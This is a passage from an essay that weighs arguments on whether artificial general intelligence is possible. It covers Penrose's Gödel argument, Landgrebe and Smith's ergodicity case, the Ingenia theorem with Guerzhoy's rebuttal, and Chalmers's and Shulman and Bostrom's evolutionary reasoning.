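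Penrose revived the argument in two books. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two versions in the second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and considers the less noticed one more interesting. In it, Penrose supposes that some formal system F captures all his reasoning. He believes his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound too. So must F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". He therefore knows that the Gödel sentence for F′ is true. F′ can't prove that sentence, but if he is F, then F′ should be able to work out anything he can. From this contradiction, he concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning.

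This version doesn't require anyone to inspect a complicated program and judge whether it is consistent. But it requires Penrose to know that his own reasoning is sound, and Chalmers argues that this assumption alone produces a contradiction. If so, the contradiction doesn't show that F is the faulty assumption. Mathematicians also have reason to doubt their own soundness. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" beliefs count, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Penrose never makes clear which beliefs those are.

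If human thought is not computable, something in the brain must be doing what no computer can. Penrose looks for it in a future theory of physics that would explain how a quantum system, which can be in a combination of several states, settles into one. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he holds that which state results is neither random nor determined by an algorithm. He thinks the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) treats this theory of the quantum brain as entirely separate from the logical argument, so the theory could be right even if the logic is wrong. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chalmers as saying that readers who reject the logic have little reason to accept the physics.

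The critic Stanley Klein doubts that quantum effects could influence nerve cells, because the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy and constantly vibrating. An experiment could answer him by showing that microtubules hold quantum states long enough to influence nerve cells, and that disturbing those states changes which cells fire in a way ordinary chemistry can't explain.

That would be a major discovery, but it would not show that the brain does anything non-computable. A quantum computer can solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can. No set of measurements could show directly that a process is non-computable, because a program could always reproduce a finite list of results by storing the list. Penrose would need indirect support, such as a new physical theory that contains a non-computable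 law and makes other precise predictions that experiments confirm.

### The opposing argument from physics

Many people who think AGI is possible also start from physics and build on the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. Because the thesis covers only such procedures, it does not settle whether a computer can imitate a brain.

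In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about the physical world. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that others base on this principle before they attack it:

- The brain is a finite physical system.
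- It changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the state of an isolated system at the start into its state at time t. H describes the system's energy, and ħ is a constant of nature.
- By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any desired precision, so there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

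The argument does not depend on quantum computers. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one to any desired precision, although doing so may take enormous computing resources.

Unlike Gödel's theorems, the two principles that this argument draws on are unproven. Nobody has proved the Church-Turing thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that every attempt so far to define an abstract computing machine has led to the same set of computable functions, as Krajewski notes. Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about nature, and a single non-computable physical process would refute it. Using it against Penrose therefore assumes that he is wrong. But Penrose has no direct evidence of such a process, and as far as anyone knows, computers can approximate the current laws of physics to any desired accuracy.

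The argument also doesn't show how to build an AGI. If it works, it shows that no law of logic or physics prevents a computer from doing what a brain does, but the simulation might need more information or computing power than people could ever obtain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations that describe a brain, or measure the state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Unlike Penrose, they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if those equations and its starting state were known.

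### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and extended it in a second edition in 2025 and in the essay of October 2026. They classify the human organism as a complex system, meaning one that evolves, draws energy from outside, depends on its context, and has no fixed set of possible states. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that no one can ever obtain an adequate model of a complex system, so no program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

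The mathematical part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A system is ergodic if following one example for a long time gives the same averages as looking at all the possible cases at once. For instance, over a long enough period, a molecule in an undisturbed bottle of water spends equal time in equal volumes of the bottle, just as a snapshot shows the molecules spread evenly through it.

In symbols, let T move the system forward by one step and let f be any quantity we can measure. If the system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state x, the average

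(f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)) / n

approaches the average of f over all possible states as n grows. An equivalent definition is that the system can't be divided into separate regions, each with some chance of containing it, that it never leaves. If the two averages differ, the process is non-ergodic, and what you see depends on where you started and what has happened since.

Landgrebe and Smith use the physicist Ole Peters's example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

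Suppose many players start with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the median player has about 50 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead. A few players hold nearly all the money, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own prospects.

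The same problem can affect machine learning. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on past examples, and the usual mathematical guarantees apply only if future cases come from the same distribution as those examples. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so training data can never adequately represent what a machine will face. If they are right, good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

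But a system can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. The calculations above describe Peters' gamble completely, and a short program could do them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is unusually simple and warn that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. So their case depends on showing that brains and societies lack usable regularities, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't show.

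A non-ergodic system can also be easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it forever. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over both coins is 50% heads, but no single run of tosses settles at 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after seeing three heads in a row, a program can calculate odds of 729 to 1 that the first coin was picked and adjust its predictions accordingly.

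A model can also work in new conditions without a guarantee that it will. People drive in cities they have never visited, though no theorem proves that their training will carry over. A change in the world can make a model fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often and how badly.

### The universal approximation theorem

Defenders of neural networks often answer such arguments with the universal approximation theorem, which is why Guerzhoy doubted that a network's capacity was the real obstacle. A simple network computes a layer of weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and adds up the results with further weights. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a network with one such layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like, if the layer is wide enough. Later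 work showed that almost any fixed curve will do, as long as it is not a polynomial.

To see why, suppose the fixed curve is an S-shape so steep that it is almost a step. Subtracting a copy of the curve shifted slightly to the right leaves a narrow bump. If the outdoor temperature never changes by more than one degree in ten minutes, 144 bumps of the right heights, one for each ten minutes, can trace a day's temperature to within about a degree. More and narrower bumps would trace it more closely.

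If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, the universal approximation theorem implies that a large enough neural network could approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but object to this use of it. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It covers only a limited range of inputs, whereas new ones keep arising in the world. It also assumes a fixed function, while the right response to the same words may change from one day to the next.

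They are right that training may not find the weights. Their other two objections are weaker. Eyes and ears respond only within certain limits, so even an unfamiliar scene reaches the brain as a new combination of signals within a limited range. If the right response depends on what happened earlier, the earlier events can be part of the input. The function would then map everything a person has experienced so far to what they do next. That function would be extremely complicated, and perhaps impossible to learn from any realistic number of examples, but a changing context doesn't make it impossible to represent.

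### Does a machine need a complete model?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) finds that the evidence in Landgrebe and Smith's book supports the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, but not the stronger claim that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with perpetual motion and say that it is mathematically impossible, like a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing showed would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in the book, but finds repeated statements that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can do the job.

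The book says that better mathematics would require a revolution that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. The 2026 essay is closer to his reading, because Landgrebe and Smith describe the models they need as unobtainable "in practice" and say they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics. If that were true for every route to AGI, AGI would still be infeasible. But this is a forecast about what people will discover, so it needs a different kind of evidence than a theorem does.

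Rapaport also questions why a machine would need such a complete model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car could match them without being perfectly safe. The book gives examples of machines that miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people do these things too. Useful models always leave things out. A balloonist doesn't need to track every atom of gas in the balloon, and most of that information would be a distraction.

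Landgrebe and Smith have denied that they demand perfection. They argue that mathematics cannot model any complex system well enough, even a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar place. This answers the charge that they set an impossible standard, but leaves open how good a model would have to be. An argument that partial models will always fall short of AGI would need a threshold like the one John Lawson calculated for fusion reactors.

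Human brains already cope with the same shifting world. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. A physical system can therefore deal with such a world without first having a complete mathematical model of it. Brains and computers may differ in some way that prevents computers from doing the same, but the world's unpredictability can't be that difference, since both would face it. People are also often bad at forecasting wars and stock prices, and an AGI would only have to do as well as they do.

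The argument also conflates reproducing an ability with predicting a particular person. A program might need impossibly detailed knowledge of your neighbour's brain, and of everything they will experience by next Thursday, to predict what they will say that day. But it needs only to give sensible replies to hold a conversation as well as your neighbour, even if your neighbour would have replied differently. Similarly, two competent doctors may choose different words, and even different tests, for the same patient.

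Weather models show the same difference. Small errors in the starting measurements grow so fast that a forecast for a given day a month ahead is nearly useless, yet the model still produces realistic storms and cold fronts. The book argues that approximations of complex systems must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". That is a serious objection to long-range forecasts, but a machine could diverge from one person's exact behaviour and still behave intelligently.

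Landgrebe and Smith reply to the argument from physics in a similar way. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process, and would not predict an open environment. But a living person also follows only one path and can't predict the environment either. If the simulation responded to new events as that person would, it would be as intelligent as they are. Whether anyone could ever copy a brain in enough detail is a separate question, and Rapaport points out that AGI doesn't require such a copy. A machine only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, and it can use any method that works.

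### A prediction about unfamiliar problems

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on problems that developers have kept out of the training data, that testers continually replace, and that nobody can tune a model to solve. They think such tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that weren't in their training data.

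Taken literally, this claim is false, because almost any long question contains a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and language models answer many such questions correctly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to exclude leaked answers. They presumably mean problems that differ from the training data in some deeper way, but they don't specify how different a problem must be or what score would prove them wrong. Without those details, they could attribute any success to a hidden resemblance to the training data.

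We would expect today's systems to fail such tests if AGI is impossible, but also if AGI is merely hard and these systems are not good enough. Much of the 2026 essay is about flaws in existing benchmarks, including leaked questions and tests that reject correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith concede that these flaws don't vindicate their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A compromised benchmark can't establish whether a model has an ability.

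## Whether human-level behaviour is too hard to learn from data

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could ever write a program that behaves as intelligently as a person. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that such a program may exist, because they assume that human thought is a form of computation. But they claim to prove that finding it by machine learning is intractable, even with perfect data and learning methods that nobody has invented yet. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build an AGI by training it on examples of human behaviour.

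### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and every possible learning method is available free of charge. If the task is intractable even then, van Rooij and colleagues reason, it must be at least as hard in real life. They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- **s** is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations.
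- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **Bₛ** is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s.
- **D** is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often each pairing of a situation with a behaviour occurs. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples from D as time allows.
- **A** is the program that Dr. Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is the behaviour it chooses in situation s.
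- **K** is the greatest length that the program can have, given the available memory.
- **ε(n)** is the margin by which A must beat chance, and **δ(n)** is how often the learning method must produce such a program.

The method succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), it finds a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A behaves as a person might. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would do so. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours suit each situation, random choice scores 5%, and a program that scored 6% could be good enough. The method could also fail in 99 attempts out of 100 and still be good enough. The only restriction is that neither ε(n) nor δ(n) may shrink too fast as situations get longer, so each must eventually stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

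Van Rooij and colleagues also allow the program A to be fast to run, so any difficulty lies in finding it.

### Exponential growth and NP-hardness

The crudest way to reproduce human behaviour would be a table that lists a response to every situation. If the situations are described in text that uses five bits (zeros or ones) per letter, each extra letter multiplies the number of rows by 32.

| Length of the situation | Bits (n) | Rows in the table |
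|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 20 | about a million |
| 12 letters | 60 | about 10^18 |
| 54 letters | 270 | about 10^81, more than the atoms in the observable universe |
| 200 letters | 1,000 | about 10^301 |

A short program can cover a vast number of cases, as the rules of addition do, so a learner doesn't need to fill in the whole table. But about 10^301 programs are 1,000 bits long, so Dr. Ingenia can't try them all and needs a method that uses the examples to find a good one quickly.

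Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Doubling n makes an n³ method take eight times as long, but it squares the number of steps in a 2ⁿ method. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are fast to check, as with a completed sudoku grid. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

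Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This belief is known as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve fast. Nobody has proved it, so any result that relies on it is conditional. Guerzhoy notes that arguments that learning is intractable rely on this belief or on a stronger version that also covers methods that make random choices.

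### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues build their proof on a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, which they take from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. It supplies examples, each of which pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y, and a size limit k. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of size k or less predicts y from x perfectly.
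- No program of size k or less, fast or slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case is tiny for large n. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it is about 10^−30, so no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which case holds. Hirahara's result implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

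The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and give M the examples.
3. Run M many times and collect the programs it produces.
4. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the one with the best score.
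5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that no program beats chance.

This procedure almost always gives the right answer. Suppose M finds a useful program in 1% of its runs and a useful program is right 51% of the time. If a perfect program exists, 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one useful program. Testing each of the 500 programs on 250,000 fresh examples would reliably distinguish 51% from 50%. If no program beats chance, none of the 500 can. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist.

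### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that calling it inevitable would require a tractable method that is sure to find the right program, and that the theorem rules out any such method. That would be a modest conclusion, because projects often succeed without a guarantee.

They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one complete human capacity such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "decoys". A decoy may seem human in casual use, but it will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations, and rigorous tests will reveal this. They think building the capacities one at a time can't help, because a tractable way to build and combine the parts would be a tractable way to build the whole.

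Their prediction about tests is hard to refute. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If a system fails a strict test, that supports the prediction, and if it passes, they can say the test wasn't strict enough.

The claim that present systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar is also doubtful. There are about 10^30 possible strings of 20 letters. If a billion of them would be suitable replies to a question, a random string has a one in 10^21 chance of being suitable. A chatbot that gave a suitable reply to one question in a hundred would beat chance by almost one percentage point, and current chatbots do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the bar applies as situations grow without limit, so a system might do well on short questions and fall towards chance on long ones. But then no test with questions of a fixed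 length can show that a system fails to meet the bar.

The theorem is also about matching human behaviour, which an AGI doesn't always have to do. A chess program that plays better than any person often chooses moves no person would, and those moves would be failures under the formal definition.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. A version of his reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

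He objects that D stands for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a fast process could generate. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having no special connection to human cognition. It would then solve Dr. Ingenia's original task without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

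The proof does work if M has to learn from every distribution of this kind, but it then shows only that some patterns are unlearnable even though a fast program could produce them. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is a short, fast program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. If y were one bit of a secretly keyed hash of x, a learner could study millions of examples and still predict the next one no better than chance.

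Most human behaviour has structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that their proof covers only distributions that a fast process can generate. But this restriction excludes very little, because a fast process can also generate endless gibberish that no person would write.

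Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "AGI" in it with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well. Its five best guesses out of 1,000 categories included the right one about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

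Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases of an intractable problem may be solvable in practice, but ImageNet is not a small case, because n is about 1.2 million bits for a photograph of the size that the network used. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example that avoids the question of size. Suppose a learner has to tell dark images from light ones, and the true dividing line is an average brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images. But a learner that assumes there is some cut-off can set it at the average brightness of the brightest image it has seen labelled "dark". After 300 random examples, it has a 95% chance of misjudging fewer than 1% of new images, whatever their size. The size of the table of responses is therefore a poor guide to how hard a pattern is to learn.

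The objection also weakens the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than any real engineer's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her problem easier by providing perfect data and setting a low bar, but harder by requiring success on distributions that have nothing to do with people. The result therefore sets no lower limit on how hard the real task is.

The formal task also restricts Dr. Ingenia to drawing examples, while a real engineer can choose a situation and ask people how they would respond. Such questions can make learning much easier. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can efficiently identify any finite-state machine, a simple program with a fixed amount of memory, if it can ask about inputs of its choice and receive a counterexample to each wrong guess. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these machines are intractable to learn from random examples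 alone.

In a 2026 article on psychology and AI, van Rooij still treats the theorem as established and says that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The article doesn't answer the objection about distributions.

Guerzhoy says that the structure of human behaviour might make learning from it tractable or intractable, and that nobody has proved either. He doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

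### Hard in general, easy in particular

Computer scientists call a problem hard in the worst case if every method for solving it is slow on at least some instances. Other instances may be easy. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether each statement in a set can be made true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied.

SAT is NP-hard if conditions can offer three alternatives, such as "A or B or C". If each offers at most two, the problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even with millions of conditions. The condition "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. Choices like this force others, and the computer only has to check whether these chains lead to a contradiction. Someone who called a particular list of conditions intractable because SAT is NP-hard would be wrong if the list was a case of 2-SAT. Van Rooij and colleagues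 make the same mistake if they call human behaviour unlearnable because some distributions are.

Practical problems are often much easier than the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances provide most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. Cryptographers design codes so that typical cases are hard to break, not just the worst ones. Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn depends on whether its typical cases are hard, as with codes, or much easier than the worst case, as with the chip.

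### The no-free-lunch theorem and inductive bias

Majumdar's point that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable pattern is known as the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem may seem to support van Rooij and colleagues. Suppose a situation consists of three yes-or-no facts, so that there are eight possible situations, and each has a yes-or-no answer. A learner has seen six of the answers. Four rules fit them, one for each way to fill in the missing two. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get both right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. On average it gets half of them right, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for larger problems, provided that every possible rule is equally likely.

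But the rules we meet in the world are not equally likely. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026), a chapter for students, warns against a common misreading of the theorem. Under the theorem, no method is best for every problem, but one method can still be better than another for a particular problem. The learner in the brightness example did well because it correctly assumed a cut-off.

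Useful learners depend on an inductive bias. The 2012 ImageNet network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. A method without this bias would have needed far more examples.

The Ingenia theorem goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect. Most of the rules in the no-free-lunch average have no short description, so nobody would expect to learn them. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable even though a short, fast and perfect program is guaranteed to exist in one of its two cases. This makes the Ingenia theorem a more interesting result about learning in general, but it still doesn't show whether some inductive bias suits human behaviour.

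Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows which inductive bias would produce an AGI and that people might never find out. Critics of language models could reasonably stress this obstacle, but no theorem shows that it is permanent.

### Is proving theorems too hard for AI?

Dean and Naibo (2024) make a similar argument about mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. They argue that AI won't radically change how hard it is to settle open questions, because the task is inherently difficult for any computing system, as it is for people.

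They treat the discovery of proofs as the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from a given set of axioms strong enough for modern mathematics. No program can do this for every statement. A program can check every possible proof in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there is none, it will run forever, and nobody can tell in general when to give up. Limiting the search to proofs up to a certain length makes the question answerable, but still NP-hard.

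None of this is controversial. The disputed step is Dean and Naibo's explicit premise that these classifications accurately measure how hard it is to discover proofs. Mathematicians work on statements that interest them, often because they connect to earlier results, rather than on statements chosen at random or designed to be as hard as possible. The statements they choose may be much easier than the worst case, so the argument has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem.

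Dean and Naibo consider three successes that might count against their argument. In 1996, a theorem-proving program solved the Robbins problem, a question about the laws of logic that had been open for about 60 years. In 2016, a program for solving SAT showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. More recently, researchers combined a language model with other software to find larger cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line.

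They reply that all three relied on brute force, with software generating candidates and testing them. They add that each result was logically simple, in the sense that a finite object, such as a derivation or a set of points, is enough to confirm it. They conclude that the successes don't make proofs in general any easier to find.

The second example took more than brute force. There are about 10^2,355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers between two groups, so no computer could check them one by one. The program finished in about two days on 800 processors because it could rule out enormous numbers of divisions at once. SAT is NP-hard, but this instance had enough structure for a computer to solve it.

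More recent results would be harder to explain in this way. Dean and Naibo give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an open question. It is equivalent to the claim that every one of infinitely many numbers passes a certain test, so no finite list of successful tests can confirm it. If the proof that an Anthropic mathematician announced with Claude in November 2026 is correct, AI has contributed to a result that doesn't fit the pattern Dean and Naibo describe.

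That proof would count against the premise that worst-case difficulty reflects what mathematicians face. It wouldn't refute the theorems behind their argument, which are consistent with any number of individual questions being easy. A single success is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show how many other problems the same system failed to solve, or how much the mathematician contributed. A better test would be to choose a list of open problems in advance and count how many of them AI systems solve, with and without human help.

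Dean and Naibo's argument would leave AGI untouched even if it were sound, because no person can settle every mathematical question either.

### What a repaired theorem would have to prove

Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to repair the Ingenia theorem, though he doesn't claim it can be done. The repair would have to start with a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because van Rooij and colleagues describe the distribution D in words, and a proof that a distribution is hard to learn must define it precisely. An alternative would be to prove that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary, which Guerzhoy says he would find highly interesting.

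Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow instructions to encrypt a message, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to predict as encrypted text. But they usually need pen and paper for long calculations. The steps may be much easier to learn if the data include what people write down, and leaving it out makes the task unnatural. No learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but people without the key couldn't either, and an AGI wouldn't need to. The procedures people use may also all be available already as computer code, or close to it, and a learner could pick them up from the code. This approach would therefore also have to show that an AGI needs to learn the unlearnable part.

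A proof that human-level behaviour is too hard to learn from data would also have to deal with every possible inductive bias. For any fixed pattern that a program can produce, a trivial learning method could ignore the data and always output that program. An engineer couldn't use this method without already knowing the answer. But a theorem that covers all learning methods, as the Ingenia theorem is meant to, would have to exclude this method and others with too much of the answer built in, while still covering biases that researchers could realistically discover.

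A proof of NP-hardness describes how the required resources grow as n increases without limit, but people deal with situations of limited length. To show that the route is infeasible, a theorem would need to give the data and computation required at that length and show that they exceed any realistic supply. The repaired theorem would also have to be consistent with evolution having produced human brains using limited resources.

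## What the human brain and its evolution show

Evolution produced the human brain from materials on Earth in a few billion years. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, yet it lets people learn languages, repair engines and prove theorems. So general intelligence is physically possible, and it can fit in a small space and run on little power.

The brain's existence doesn't prove that engineers can find a design that works, or that the design could run on a digital computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical object but denies that any program could match it. A brain also demonstrates only what one person can do. Nobody is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and composer at once, so if an AGI has to match specialists in every field, no single brain has the required range, though a large enough team of people does.

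### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to get from the brain's existence to a forecast. By "AI" he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a looser standard than some definitions of AGI. "Before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are events such as a nuclear war, or a decision not to build AI, that stop people from using an ability they have. His evolutionary argument runs:

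1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long. That is, they will simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
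3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In both arguments, most of the dispute is about premise 2. Chalmers supports the evolutionary version by noting that evolution has no foresight, so designers with foresight should be much faster. He admits that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. He supports the emulation version partly with the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process. That supports the possibility of emulation in principle, but not a forecast.

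Chalmers can also answer Lucas and Penrose without finding a mistake in their logic, because neither of his arguments requires the AI to be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on some exotic quantum process, engineers might build devices that use the same process. So even a successful argument from Gödel's theorem would rule out programs but not other artefacts. To block both of Chalmers's arguments, a critic would have to appeal to something like a non-physical mind that influences behaviour and that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for one this strong.

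In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

### Would people notice if intelligence were a fluke?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide premise 2 of the evolutionary argument into two inferences. The first is that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, because evolution produced it. The second is that intelligence is therefore not extremely difficult to engineer. They concentrate on the first inference, which has a serious flaw.

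Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because certain facts had to hold for anyone to exist to observe them. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that every respondent had a winning ticket, whatever the odds of winning.

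How much damage this does depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** You should reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers, such as all the intelligent beings that exist.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Because you exist, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

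In a hypothetical universe with 1,000 planets that have life, it seems equally probable that intelligence is easy to evolve and appears on 500 of the planets, or that it is hard to evolve and appears on exactly one. Every civilisation has the same population.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone, what matters is the share of observers who would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. That share is 100% on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the number of observers matters too. There are 500 times as many if intelligence is easy to evolve, so the odds become 500 to 1 in favour of "easy". If fossils and genetics then favoured "hard" by 100 to 1, someone who accepts SIA would still think "easy" five times as probable.

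With the 10^1000 figure, SIA outweighs any evidence that scientists could collect. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. Many people would take this as a reason to reject SIA, since it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Another odd consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives a definite positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

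We find ourselves on an old planet with no sign of aliens. Few observers would see this if intelligence always arose quickly and spread across the galaxy, so SIA doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution. It allows intelligence to be much rarer than once per solar system, and rules out only the cases where intelligence is an extreme fluke.

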